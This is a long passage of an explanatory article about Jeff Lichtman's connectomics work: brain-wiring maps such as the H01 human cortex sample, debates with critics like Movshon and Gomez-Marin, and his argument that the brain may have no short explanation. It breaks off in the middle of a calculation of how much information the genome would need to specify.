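# Jeff Lichtman's doubt that the brain can be simply understood

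## Jeff Lichtman and the mapping of brain wiring

Jeff Lichtman is a Harvard neuroscientist who maps the wiring of brains, down to every connection between the nerve cells in a piece of tissue. He thinks such maps may one day describe a brain completely, but doubts they will give anyone a simple understanding of how it works. In late 2024 the physicist Sean Carroll asked him on the podcast *Mindscape* whether neuroscience was coming closer to understanding the brain. Lichtman said no, and added that he was not sure understanding was the right goal. He accepts that brains are physical, and told Carroll there is no magic in them apart from enormous complexity.

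### Neurons and the first pictures of them

Nerve cells, or neurons, carry the brain's signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, a set of branches called dendrites that receive input, and one long outgoing wire called the axon. Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses. Excitatory synapses push the receiving cell towards firing and inhibitory synapses hold it back. If enough excitation arrives at about the same time, the cell crosses a threshold and sends an electrical pulse, called an action potential, down its axon to the next cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Lichtman roughly estimates that each receives input from 10,000 others and sends output to another 10,000.

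A connectome is a complete map of the synaptic connections in a nervous system or part of one, and connectomics is the work of making and analysing such maps. For most of the history of neuroscience, nobody could attempt one. In 1873 the Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi found a stain that fills about one neuron in a hundred, apparently at random, with dark crystals out to the tips of its branches. Because so few cells took the stain, a single neuron stood out against its unstained neighbours. Using Golgi's stain, the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal inferred that signals run through a neuron in one direction, in through the dendrites and out along the axon, and his inference has held up. The two men shared the Nobel Prize in 1906.

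In *Connectomics*, an undated interview from the field's early years, Lichtman pointed out that the stain could not show how many axons converge on one cell, or how many cells one axon reaches. Cajal's drawings left out still more. Lichtman and his longtime collaborator Viren Jain, who leads the connectomics team at Google, write in *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) that Cajal drew only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. Lichtman calls these drawings stick figures, and says that many neuroscientists of his generation took them for the brain itself. A map of every wire avoids this selection, but Jain and Lichtman acknowledge that it also makes it much harder to pick out the pathway that serves any one function.

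### From salivary glands to Brainbow

Lichtman's work on dense maps of brain wiring grew out of his research on nerves outside the brain. For his doctorate at Washington University in St. Louis in the 1970s, he studied a cluster of neurons that controls salivation in the rat. Lichtman (2021) explained the method in *Connectomics at the Nano and Petascale*, a lecture recorded two years before its release. He stimulated the incoming nerve with gradually increasing strength while an electrode recorded from one cell. In adult rats, the response usually came in a single large step, which meant that one axon supplied the cell. About a fifth of the cells had a second input, always too weak to make the cell fire. In newborn rats, the response rose in several small steps, five in one example, each produced by a different axon.

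Early in life, most axons lose their contacts with a given cell, and the axon that remains adds synapses to it. Neuroscientists call the loss synapse elimination. Lichtman next recorded from pairs of cells to find out which shared an axon. He found no order. Close neighbours could have different axons, and the arrangement differed from one cluster to the next.

The results in muscle were much the same. At birth a single axon reached 80 to 85 percent of the fibres in a mouse muscle, and in the adult perhaps 5 percent. Lichtman's student Ju Lu then traced every axon that supplies a small muscle behind the mouse's ear, and did this for several muscles. No two wiring diagrams matched, not even those of the left and right ears of one animal, where one side had 14 axons and the other 15. Some axons looped back on themselves, wasting material for no visible gain. The spread from large axons to small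 ones was roughly the same each time, but someone who knew that would still not know which axon went where. Years of such results might make a person wary of summaries.

Lichtman suspects that experience forms memories in the brain through the same kind of pruning. He offers this as a theory and admits to being obsessed with it. His lecture includes tracings of single axons in the cerebellum of young and adult animals, which support the idea that pruning happens in the brain but do not show that it stores memories.

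These studies followed one axon at a time, and a stain that coloured every axon alike produced an unreadable mass. In 2007, three years after Lichtman moved to Harvard, he and his colleague Joshua Sanes published Brainbow, a genetic method that avoids this problem by making each neuron in a mouse produce its own random mixture of fluorescent proteins. Blanding compares this to the way a colour television mixes red, green and blue in *The Brainbow Connection*, a 2025 magazine profile. With more than fifty colours available, a researcher could follow an axon all the way to a muscle by its colour. The method fell short inside the brain, where the wires lie too close together for an ordinary light microscope to separate. Lichtman joked to Carroll that Brainbow had been tremendously useful for screensavers. To study the brain, he turned to electrons, which have a far shorter wavelength than light.

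### How the maps are made

The technique, serial-section electron microscopy, involves cutting tissue into very thin slices, imaging each with electrons and tracing cells from slice to slice. Researchers first soak the tissue in osmium, lead and uranium, whose large atomic nuclei deflect passing electrons. Osmium binds especially well to membranes, so the outlines of cells show up sharply in the image. The researchers then set the tissue in hard resin and cut it with a diamond knife into slices about 30 nanometres thick, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. A moving tape collects the slices in order. The knife fouls, so Lichtman's laboratory has to change it after about 3,000 slices. The laboratory's microscope, which the company Carl Zeiss built for this kind of work, scans each slice with 61 electron beams at once.

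A single image shows the wires only in cross-section. Lichtman compares it to a cut through a bowl of spaghetti and meatballs, in which the meatballs are cell bodies. In the next image, 30 nanometres deeper, a strand that runs straight down appears in the same place and a diagonal one has moved slightly to the side. Once software has aligned the images, the task is to colour in the same strand from one image to the next until its three-dimensional shape emerges. People did this by hand for the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The job took sixteen years, according to Jain's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (2024).

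Machine learning now does most of the colouring. Google's flood-filling networks start from a point inside a cell and spread outwards through the stack of images until they have filled the object. This produces fragments of neurons. To decide whether two neighbouring fragments belong together, the software fills again from each one and joins them if the results agree. Other networks, trained on human examples, find the synapses.

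The software sometimes mistakenly splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one. Settings that reduce the splits tend to produce more merges, so people have to proofread the result.

### One cubic millimetre of human cortex

Lichtman's group and Google applied these methods to a piece of human brain, and Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues described the result in 2024 in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. Surgeons had removed the tissue from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a diseased area beneath it. The sample is a thin slab, about 3 millimetres by 2 and 0.17 millimetres thick, with a volume of about one cubic millimetre. The dataset, named H01, comes from 5,019 slices and fills 1.4 petabytes, or 1,400 terabytes. The team counted 57,180 cells, of which 16,087 were neurons and about twice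 as many were glia, the supporting cells of the brain. Software detected just under 150 million synapses.

H01 is still a draft in many places. In the version of the tracing that the team used for its analysis, the 104 neurons that people corrected by hand needed an average of 504 split repairs and 257 merge repairs each. The synapse detector missed 11 percent of excitatory synapses and 35 percent of inhibitory ones. Shapson-Coe and colleagues judged that no single laboratory could proofread the whole volume and opened it to outside volunteers.

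Even so, H01 revealed some unexpectedly strong connections. In the sample, 96.5 percent of connections between an axon and another cell consist of one synapse, and fewer than one in a thousand have four or more. Yet one neuron made 53 synapses on a single neighbour, a count that the team checked by proofreading the axon. Most of that axon's other contacts looked incidental, which fits Peters' rule, the idea that the closeness of axons and dendrites is enough to predict which of them form synapses. The strong pairs fit the rule less well. They were far more common in the real tissue than in a simulation in which each axon made its usual number of synapses but placed them at random on any dendrite within reach. Splits in the tracing probably hide more strong pairs, since an axon traced only in part appears to make fewer synapses than it does. Jain suggests that strong pairs may serve fast responses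 or especially important memories, but H01 contains no recordings of activity that could test either idea.

The other surprise was a handful of axons coiled into knots, which the team calls whorls. Lichtman estimates in Blanding's profile that there are about twenty among 200 million axons. Nobody knows what they do, or whether healthy brains have them. The tissue looked normal under a light microscope, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out an effect of long-term epilepsy or the drugs that treat it.

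### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

A human brain is about a million times the size of the H01 sample, so imaging it at the same resolution would produce 1.4 zettabytes of data (1.4 million petabytes). A mouse brain, at about 500 cubic millimetres, would produce 0.7 exabytes (700 petabytes). Lichtman's own figure for the mouse is one exabyte in his interview with Carroll and "on the order of exabytes" in Blanding's profile. Such estimates depend heavily on the thickness of the slices. Cutting at 10 nanometres, which Lichtman thinks may now be possible, would triple the number of images.

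Estimates of the time needed vary even more. Lichtman told Carroll that work on a whole mouse brain could start in about five years and that the imaging might take another five. He told Blanding that it would take two years with 25 of the newest microscopes. Carl Zimmer (2025), writing in the *New York Times*, estimated that the job would take decades or centuries with the methods then available. These estimates differ less than they appear to, because Lichtman was counting only the imaging and assuming better or more numerous machines. But his forecasts do tend to be too optimistic. Before the multibeam microscope arrived, he expected it to image a cubic millimetre in less than a month, but H01 took 326 days.

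In those early years he also hoped that nobody would need to map the whole brain. A kidney repeats one small filtering unit, the nephron, so understanding one nephron is enough to understand the kidney. Lichtman said that every part of the brain, by contrast, differs from every other. But he thought researchers might at some point know its recurring patterns well enough to stop mapping.

As of late 2026, scientists have finished whole-brain maps only for small animals. The largest, published by Berg, Beckett and colleagues in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026), covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with 166,691 neurons according to the preprint. A Harvard, Google and Janelia collaboration has also mapped the whole brain of a young zebrafish, according to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project page. No mammal's brain is close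 to being fully mapped. The Harvard-led mouse project aims to map ten cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of the brain, as a test of feasibility, according to the grant summary in NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS*.

### What a wiring map omits

Even an error-free wiring map would lack much of what determines how a circuit behaves. It would not show the strength of each synapse, which experience can change without changing the wiring. It would also not show when signals arrive, and whether a neuron fires depends on which inputs arrive together. The map would also omit ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through a cell's membrane and cause one neuron to respond to a stimulus with a single pulse and another with a burst. Neuromodulators, substances such as dopamine and serotonin, can alter how an entire circuit works without any change that a standard electron microscope would detect.

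Lichtman does not dispute any of this. He told Carroll that the diagram shows where information could flow but not how it flows, and he considers even the worm, whose wiring was mapped long ago, a challenge to simulate. Some of the missing information can be recovered. In H01, software classified synapses as excitatory or inhibitory, largely by their appearance, with about 85 percent accuracy or slightly better. Jain and Lichtman expect AI to infer more, including synaptic strengths, from maps combined with recordings of activity. For the zebrafish project, researchers recorded the activity of the animal's neurons during a set of behaviours and then mapped the same brain.

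## 2012 to 2021: the dispute over what a wiring map can show

Supporters and critics of connectomics agreed that a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a circuit does, but disagreed about whether to make one anyway and how much could be learned from it. In 2012 there was little evidence to settle the matter. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, the worm *C. elegans* was still the only animal whose connectome had been fully mapped.

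### Seung and the wiring of the self

Sebastian Seung, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the best-known advocate of brain mapping. He had trained as a theoretical physicist and spent years on mathematical theories of how networks of neurons might produce thought. By 2005 he had lost faith in the work, because nobody could look inside a brain to check the theories. He told Cook (2015), in *Sebastian Seung's Quest to Map the Human Brain*, that decades might pass without anyone learning whether any of the theories was right. He turned to writing software that traces neurons through stacks of microscope images, and in 2012 he published a popular book, *Connectome: How the Brain's Wiring Makes Us Who We Are*.

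Seung claims that a person's memories, skills and personality lie in the connections between neurons. He compares the brain's electrical activity to a river and the connectome to the riverbed, which keeps the shape that earlier water gave it and steers the water that follows. As evidence he points to people who have been revived from near death. In 1999 a young doctor named Anna Bagenholm fell through the ice of a Norwegian stream and spent more than an hour under it. Her heart stopped and her temperature fell to about 14 degrees Celsius, yet within months she was back at work. Her memories survived a long period in which her brain had almost no activity, so they cannot have depended on continuous activity. But the case does not establish that they were stored in the wiring.

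### The Columbia debate of 2012

On 2 April 2012 Seung defended his position in a debate at Columbia University with Anthony Movshon, a neurophysiologist at New York University, over whether the brain's wiring makes us who we are. Zimmer (2012) announced the event in *The Great Brain Debate*. He was to moderate it with the radio host Robert Krulwich, and he also asked whether a large mapping programme should take people and funds from other research.

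NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), by a blogger who watched the live stream, describes Seung pulling back in his first remarks from the claims about identity in his lectures and about immortality in his book. Near the end he said that he just wanted to map some connections. According to Hutton's *Brain Brawl*, Seung said this in response to Movshon, who had suggested a parallel with Henry Markram. Markram had declared in 2009 that he would simulate a whole human brain within ten years, and Seung was keen to distance himself from him. Seung hoped to map one cubic millimetre of mouse brain in his lifetime.

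Despite the joke, he still held that tracing every connection was the best way to understand perception and memory, and that it might expose the faulty wiring behind schizophrenia and autism, which he calls "connectopathies". His modesty had faded by 2015, when he was planning to find a specific memory in a mouse's wiring and Cook's profile again linked the connectome to a person's essence.

Movshon said he had nothing against gathering information, but he thought the connectome was the wrong way to do it. A connectome records the connections of one individual, whereas he thought answering the big questions required finding patterns of wiring and activity that different brains share. Someone who knew every connection would still have to explain how the connections produce a perception or a memory. Movshon also cited research by Todd Sacktor suggesting that molecular switches inside neurons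 and at synapses help to maintain memories. A wiring map would not show these switches. If Sacktor is right, Bagenholm's memories may have survived partly in those molecules, and the riverbed in Seung's metaphor would have to include them as well as the wiring.

Movshon also argued, less convincingly, that studying a computer's hardware reveals nothing about its software. This is true of a desktop computer, because the same circuits can run any program. But he called the brain a special-purpose computer, and NeuroDojo noted that the two remarks are in tension. The circuits of a machine that does one job reveal a good deal about that job.

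The worm was a harder case for Seung to explain. Researchers had had its wiring diagram since 1986 and still could not explain its behaviour. Seung blamed the difficulty of recording from the worm's neurons. Zimmer replied that if wiring were what mattered, researchers should be able to explain the behaviour without those recordings.

Krulwich asked Movshon how he would understand the brain without a connectome. Movshon called neuroscience a cottage industry, in which many laboratories each study one part and publish what they find. He expected that understanding the parts better would lead to an understanding of the whole.

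### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Movshon stated his case more precisely in April 2016, in a debate in New York with Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute. In his abstract, he accepted that the form of a circuit constrains its function, but wrote that knowing the form alone is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding brain function. Lichtman would agree that it is not sufficient, so the dispute is over whether it is necessary.

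Movshon thought it was not, because models of what a circuit is for offer a better route than the details of how it is built. Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Watch the Great Debate on Connectomics* (2016) records his argument that nobody needs to know the exact vibration of every string to understand Beethoven's music. Helmstaedter replied that decades of research had already produced many models of how the cortex might compute, but few that recordings of activity could clearly refute. Wiring maps might provide the missing evidence. He also asked how Movshon knew that single neurons and connections were too fine a level of detail. The right level is obvious for Beethoven because there is a score, but nobody has one for the cortex, and Helmstaedter preferred to measure first.

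Both men accepted that anatomy had helped explain the retina. Movshon called the retina a special case because researchers already understood what its circuit does. Helmstaedter saw the retina and the fly's visual system as early examples of what maps of the cortex might do.

Later research on the worm gives some support to each side. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle longstanding brain structure function mystery* describes two preprints from Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton, which compared the worm's anatomical wiring with a map of how signals pass between its neurons. Most features of the two networks differ, but the wiring can still predict the neurons' activity in a complicated way, because most of the signalling runs along the wires. These findings make it hard to argue either that function can be read directly from a wiring diagram or that the diagram is dispensable.

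### Lichtman's answer to the critics

Lichtman took part in neither debate. He and his colleague Joshua Morgan had replied to the critics in a 2013 essay, *Why not connectomics?* They accept a good part of the ten objections they discuss, but argue that wiring maps, despite their limitations, will reveal essential features of circuits that researchers could not find otherwise.

The most basic objection is that a wiring map shows structure, not activity. Some signals spread between neurons without synapses, and some synapses carry no signal. Morgan and Lichtman reply that understanding the brain requires the map, whatever else researchers may need. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (Gomez-Marin, 2021) quotes them asking how anyone could really know how the thing works "without knowing the parts list and what is connected to what." This directly contradicts Movshon's claim that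 form is unnecessary. Their reply is more an intuition than a proof, since people predict the behaviour of many things without a parts list.

Another objection is that one circuit can do several jobs. In the crab's stomach, for instance, certain neurons switch from one rhythm to another while their wiring stays the same. An observer could not tell from the wiring diagram alone which rhythm the neurons were producing. But the diagram would show which cells could take part in both rhythms, and that would help explain the switch.

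Different circuits can also do the same job. Lichtman had found this himself in the ear muscles of mice, and it supports Movshon's complaint that a connectome describes only one individual. The best reply is to map several individuals and compare them. Lichtman told Carroll about a study that did this with genetically identical worms. About 40 percent of the connections from one neuron to another were unique to a single animal. Most of these were weak connections of one synapse, while the connections made up of many synapses appeared in every worm. Comparing individual maps can therefore reveal the shared patterns that Movshon wants, but it would require mapping more than one mouse brain.

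By 1985, researchers had used the worm's wiring map, which critics often describe as a disappointment, to work out the circuit behind its response to touch. Lichtman told Carroll that scientists who study worms and flies use the animals' wiring diagrams all the time. The Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome* (2021) reports that a new map of the fly had led researchers to new types of cell and made them revise their models of circuits. Gomez-Marin, a neuroscientist in Alicante and one of the sharpest critics of connectomics, concedes that the worm's map has helped people to design and interpret experiments, but says it has taught them virtually nothing about the worm's mind. Both can be true, and the help with experiments is enough to justify a map as a research tool.

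### The medical case

Lichtman's most practical argument concerns mental illness. Pathologists can see what is wrong in tissue affected by most diseases, but schizophrenia and autism have no such visible pathology. Lichtman suspects that the fault lies in the wiring, and told Carroll that connectomics is the only way to find out. He proposes to study animal models of these disorders and tissue that surgeons remove for other reasons, like the cortex his group mapped from an epilepsy patient. In their 2026 essay, Jain and Lichtman write of connectomic "fingerprints" of disease.

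This argument has an advantage over the others because it does not depend on anyone understanding the brain. A wiring difference that appeared reliably in patients and not in other people would be useful even if nobody could say what the normal circuit computes. But that miswiring causes these disorders is still a conjecture, and it would be hard to test with one or two maps because healthy animals differ so much.

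### Description before hypotheses

These replies reflect a view about how science should proceed, which Lichtman explained to Grigori Guitchounts, a doctoral student who worked down the hall from him at Harvard and interviewed him for *An Existential Crisis in Neuroscience* (Nautilus, January 2020). Lichtman said that many scientists use "description" as an insult, but that the Hubble telescope and genomics both describe what is there, and the hypotheses come afterwards. He thinks biologists are too easily seduced by ideas that appeal to them, and then try to make the world fit them. He finds it better, and easier, to start with the world and fit the idea to it.

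He was still making the argument in late 2024. He told Carroll that most scientists begin with a guess and test it on an animal, whereas those who begin with data are "on safer ground" because whatever they see is really there. He expects a mouse connectome to have uses that he cannot foresee. He pointed out that the human genome had its doubters too, and that nobody had anticipated most of its uses.

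The claim about safety has a weakness. A hypothesis drawn from a set of data is bound to fit those data, so the fit is no evidence that it is true. The researcher still has to test it on new data, just as with a guess. Description does help researchers choose better hypotheses to test, and it protects them against theories about structures that do not exist. Seung had left theoretical work for a similar reason.

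Both sides also use the comparison with genomics. Gomez-Marin sees the genome project as a warning, because its advocates promised medical miracles and a revolution in the understanding of life but delivered neither. He adds that money and talent are limited, so one large project keeps others from happening. Lichtman's version of the comparison is more careful, since he promises only that people will find uses for the data, which also makes it hard to prove wrong.

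### A test on mouse cortex

In a 2015 paper that is an example of description-first science, Narayanan Kasthuri, Lichtman and a large team that included Seung traced every axon, dendrite and glial cell in a tiny block of mouse cortex and put the results in a public database. They had not first recorded what the neurons did or chosen the block to explain any particular function. They were still able to use the database to refute Peters' rule, which predicts synapses from closeness alone.

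Most excitatory synapses in the cortex form on spines, the small knobs that stick out from dendrites. The team counted 7,505 places where an excitatory axon touched a spine. Only 1,037 of them, about one in seven, were synapses, so an axon touching a spine does not mean the two form a synapse.

The team also tested a weaker version of the rule, in which synapses form at a random seventh of the touches, so that counting touches would predict the wiring correctly on average. They looked at repeated connections, where one axon makes more than one synapse on the same dendrite. Keeping the axons and dendrites in place, they had a computer reassign the synapses at random among the touches 80,000 times. If closeness were all that mattered, the real tissue should have looked like a typical shuffle. The median shuffle contained 52 repeated connections, but the real tissue contained 78. Some axons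 evidently form repeated connections with certain dendrites for reasons other than position.

The result supports a modest form of Lichtman's argument. A full record let the team answer a question that required data on thousands of touches that had not become synapses, which a researcher who set out to record only connections would have discarded. But the question came from Peters' rule, a decades-old theory, rather than from the data. By 2010 other anatomists had already found that several versions of the rule failed in small reconstructed blocks of tissue.

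In *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* (DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues, 2016), the Zurich neuroscientists Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin complained that complete reconstructions of tiny patches of one mouse's cortex had come nowhere near showing the average wiring of a cortical area. They wanted to look first for regularities across areas and species. On Peters' rule, they remarked that Cajal had made "a pretty good living" by inferring circuits from the overlap of axons and dendrites. Kathleen Rockland, an anatomist at Boston University, answered that the field needs both complete reconstructions and selective samples. She doubted that it was ready for principles, since chemists had to learn the properties of individual elements before anyone could draw up the periodic table.

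Kasthuri and his colleagues closed their paper by admitting that more data of this kind need not make the brain any easier to understand.

### Which details, and at what level

Guitchounts came away from his interview with Lichtman uneasy. He wrote that any description leaves some things out, and that a person must already understand something about the subject to know which details are irrelevant. If so, description cannot simply come before understanding. He was thinking of a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which the mapmakers of an empire produce a map as large as the empire. Later generations, as Cook also recalls, find the map useless and leave it to the weather.

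Helmstaedter's remark about measuring first is the best reply. When nobody knows which details matter, it is safer to record too many and discard some later. The touches that refuted Peters' rule are a good example of a detail whose value became clear only afterwards. The neuroscientist Bernhard Englitz makes a similar argument in *Connectomics bashing (II)*. He defends the connectome as a solid basis for further exploration and does not expect it to provide a final explanation.

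This does not fully answer the objection. Electron microscopy misses most molecules, so the data are already selective before anyone looks at an image. If memories depend heavily on molecules such as those Sacktor studies, a connectome will lack information crucial to memory despite its enormous detail.

Gomez-Marin goes further in his objection to *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 proposal to map a whole mouse brain, which Lichtman, Jain and Kasthuri signed along with many others. He argues that a connectome maps one level, that of synapses. To explain behaviour or thought, he says, scientists need mappings between levels, from synapses to the activity of circuits and from there to behaviour, and no amount of detail at one level will supply them. He imagines a traveller who photographs every inch of the way from Boston to Lisbon, and points out that the photographs would not show whether the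 trip was for a wedding or a funeral.

This criticism of the title is fair. It is less damaging to what Lichtman says about his own work, since he does not expect a wiring diagram to explain behaviour by itself. The best answer comes from the zebrafish project, which pairs a map with recordings from the same animal. That gives researchers data on both the synapses and the activity that Gomez-Marin wants to see linked. They would still have to work out how one gives rise to the other, but they could not do so without a record of the synapses.

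Gomez-Marin says neuroscientists concede these points when someone raises them, then plan and interpret their research as if they had not. He also thinks the policy of recording everything is the wrong way round, because good theory consists largely in knowing what to leave out. Meteorologists don't track every droplet in a cloud, and they lose little by averaging them because one droplet is much like another. Lichtman doubts that anyone can treat neurons the same way.

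## 2020 to 2024: why he doubts that the brain has a short explanation

Lichtman gave his reasons most fully in two interviews, with Guitchounts in January 2020 and with Carroll on 9 December 2024. In both he moves quickly between the limits of human minds, the complexity of the brain as a whole and the tangle of circuits that each cell belongs to. These are separate obstacles, because a more powerful mind might overcome human limits but could not find a short explanation of the brain if none exists.

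### New York City and the human mind

When Guitchounts asked whether a finished connectome would bring full understanding, Lichtman asked in return whether anyone understands New York City. People have plenty of data about the city, he told Nautilus, but so much happens there at once that nobody can say they "get" it. A brain likewise does millions of things at the same time. He told Carroll that the brain is far more complicated than the city and that no human could hold that much information.

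He blames language in particular, because a sentence puts one idea after another and so is a poor tool for describing a million simultaneous events. In a 2022 Scientific American interview, *Mapping the Brain to Understand the Mind*, he said that conscious thought has a similar limit, because people usually attend to one thing at a time. He also suggested to Guitchounts that no machine can have an output more sophisticated than itself. What a car does is trivial compared with its engineering, and he thinks the same is true of a brain. He added that nobody expects a dog to understand everything, and that a human brain is only a little bigger than a dog's.

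The dog example is a good reason to expect that some things are beyond human understanding, but not that the brain is one of them. Lichtman himself gave a counterexample in Scientific American. He said that nobody would have dreamt up the idea that light behaves both as a particle and as a spread-out wave unless the evidence had forced them to. Yet he ranks the theory of light among the most successful that humans have produced. Physicists could explain light without picturing it because they used equations, which can relate many quantities that change together.

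His remark about machines also doesn't prove by itself that the brain can't be explained. If no brain can have a thought as complicated as itself, then nobody can hold a full copy of a brain in mind, but an explanation is supposed to be simpler than the thing it explains. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The limits of the mind would rule out an explanation of the brain only if the brain cannot be simplified in a similar way.

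The question about New York sounds silly partly because it does not specify what needs explaining. A transport planner can explain why the trains fill up at eight in the morning without claiming to understand the city. Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, takes this approach to the brain. She thinks there is no single theory of the brain to test, so scientists should choose one function, such as vision, and explain it at several levels. They would identify the method the brain uses, show how circuits carry it out, and describe the resulting activity with a few variables. Guitchounts asked Lichtman whether such partial explanations could add up to an understanding of the whole. Lichtman said he would retreat to asking whether the brain can be described.

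He also proposed a more modest standard in an interview with Salt in *Behind the Largest Human Brain Reconstruction to Date*. He said the best humans can do may be to stop being surprised by what they see in brains, even if they cannot explain much of it. Many lifelong New Yorkers know their city in much the same way.

### The brain as its own shortest description

Lichtman told Carroll that to understand something is to have a compressed version of it, so that a person who has the gist no longer needs the details. There may be no such version of the brain. "If there were, the brains would've been simpler," he said. Carroll compared this to asking for a summary of an encyclopedia, and Lichtman suggested a dictionary instead. A person can learn that a dictionary is alphabetical, but its essence is every word in it.

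Evolution gives little support to this argument. Natural selection modifies existing brains and favours animals that do well enough to survive and reproduce. It has no particular tendency to find the simplest design. Lichtman told Carroll that the brain was not designed to be understood and only has to work. He also called the worm's wiring "way more complicated than it should be", with far more wires than a human designer would use. If he is right, the worm's nervous system is not the simplest that could do the job.

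Removing unnecessary wires does not necessarily make the brain's wiring simpler to describe, even if natural selection favors it because wires use energy and take up space. A thousand wires strung at random require a list of a thousand entries, while one sentence can describe a regular grid of a million.

The dictionary also supports Lichtman's argument less well than he suggests. Ordinary software can compress its text to a fraction of the original size without loss, because English is full of repeated patterns. Rules for plurals and verb endings save more space. Lichtman is right that no rule can replace the remaining information, the arbitrary pairing of words with meanings. The brain could contain a lot of such arbitrary information or only a little. It would be very hard to prove that the brain has no shorter description, since mathematicians have shown that no general method can find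 the shortest description of an object.

Lichtman's definition of understanding requires only the gist, so a summary that kept what matters would satisfy the definition even if it left out most of the wiring.

### Eight worms with the same genes

Comparing *C. elegans* worms could show how much detail can be left out. If animals with the same genes manage equally well with different wiring, the differences may not matter much. *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2021) reports the worm study that Lichtman, one of its senior scientists, later described to Carroll. The study used eight worms, ranging from newly hatched larvae to adults, though he remembered twelve. About 43 percent of the connections varied between animals, close to the figure he gave, but several worms could share a variable connection. The variable connections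 contained only 16 percent of the synapses.

To exclude errors, three people marked the synapses independently, and the team kept those on which at least two agreed. To exclude the effects of age, the team separated out the connections that grew or shrank consistently as the worms matured, which made up about 14 percent of the adult total. When the team compared its two adults with the adult worm that other researchers had mapped in 1986, about half of the connections still varied.

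Stable connections in an adult had 6.6 synapses on average, and variable ones had 1.4. A description of worms in general could therefore leave out the variable connections and keep 84 percent of the synapses. This would shorten the description only modestly, since 57 percent of the connections would remain. Researchers also could not identify the stable connections by synapse count alone, because some variable connections had many synapses and some stable ones had few. Witvliet and colleagues found no cut-off that separated the two.

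It is also unclear whether worms need the variable connections. Lichtman told Carroll that they may be noise, or may help keep cells active in the background. A worm that does well with one set of weak connections might do badly without any.

Weak connections are harder to ignore in human cortex. Nearly all the connections in H01 consist of a single synapse, so dropping the weak ones would remove almost everything. But Lichtman has a theory that might justify dropping them for some purposes. He told Salt that the weak connections may be raw material for future learning, while the rare strong ones hold what a person has already learned thoroughly, such as braking at a red light.

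Lichtman reasons from a chain of ten steps in which each cell fires only if ten others fire at the same time. Multiplying by ten at each step back along the chain, he concludes that ten billion axons would have to fire together. That figure is far too high, because he counts each axon as driving only one cell in the chain when a real axon reaches thousands. Still, a chain of strong connections would need only one axon at each step and could be a fast route for signals. If strong connections also hold well-learned skills, Lichtman's own theory would allow much of what a person has learned to be compressed into a list of fewer than one connection in a thousand.

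### One cell in many circuits

Lichtman's other argument is that even if researchers find the circuit behind one behaviour, most of the wires they see will have nothing to do with that behaviour. Each cell in the circuit receives about 10,000 inputs and also takes part in many other circuits, because the brain has to store everything an animal knows and can do.

He and Carroll discussed a well-known example, a neuron in an epilepsy patient that fired when the patient saw pictures of Jennifer Aniston. It did not fire for pictures of her with Brad Pitt or of the Eiffel Tower. Lichtman thinks the neuron was one cell in a network for Aniston, and that it may have belonged to other networks too. The researchers had only a few minutes to show pictures, so they could not have tested for most of those networks.

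In *Data and Theory*, a summer school lecture, Lichtman (2021) offered evidence from H01 that circuits are thoroughly mixed. He drew a wiring diagram by hand, grouping the neurons by cortical layer and by whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. Almost every group connected to almost every other. He called the result unpleasant and said he could not come up with a "nice theory" of how information flows through it. However, the diagram shows only whether two groups are connected, not how many synapses connect them, so it could miss a dominant pathway.

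The same lecture includes a case in which simple order did emerge. In a neck muscle of a week-old mouse, some muscle fibres still receive input from two axons. Lichtman's group counted how many fibres each pair of the muscle's six axons shared, and found that the axons could be arranged in a sequence where near neighbours shared many fibres and distant ones shared few. One axon shared 66 fibres with its nearest neighbour and then 29, 6, 4 and 1 with the others. The axons' positions in the sequence roughly predict how many fibres each of the fifteen pairs shares. The group found a similar order in all six muscles it examined, and Lichtman guessed that it might reflect the sequence in which the nervous system activates the axons.

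Cells that take part in many circuits can also behave simply as a group. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives an artificial example. In a simulated network of 5,000 units, the connections follow a pattern that confines the activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe the state of the whole network at any moment. A full table of connections between 5,000 units has 25 million entries, but by a simple calculation about 60,000 numbers are enough to specify a pattern of this kind. The example shows that a densely connected network can have a short description, but it does not show that brains have such a pattern, because the researchers built it into the network.

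Lichtman accepts that the brain probably has some rules of connectivity, perhaps in the form of recurring motifs. Researchers have already found several such rules in the worm. Pathak, Chatterjee and Sinha (2020), in *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization*, report that two neurons are more likely to form synapses if they are a matching left and right pair, were born at about the same time, have wires of similar length or share a lineage. *Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro* describes a model that grows the worm's network from the known birth times of its neurons and penalizes long connections more as the body lengthens. Witvliet and colleagues found that neurons with a large area of contact at birth are more likely to become connected later, and that neurons with many connections at birth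 gain disproportionately many new inputs.

These rules make some connections more likely than others. They do not determine exactly which connections an individual worm will have.

### What the genome can specify

A rough calculation shows how much work such rules would have to do in a human brain. H01 has about 150 million synapses in a cubic millimetre, and a brain has a volume of about a million cubic millimetres, so a round figure for the whole brain is 10^14 synapses. Imagine a list that goes through the neurons in turn and names the receiving cell for every synapse. Picking out one cell among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, since 2^36 is roughly 69 billion. The length of the list is then

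10^14 × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10^15 bits, or about 450 terabytes.

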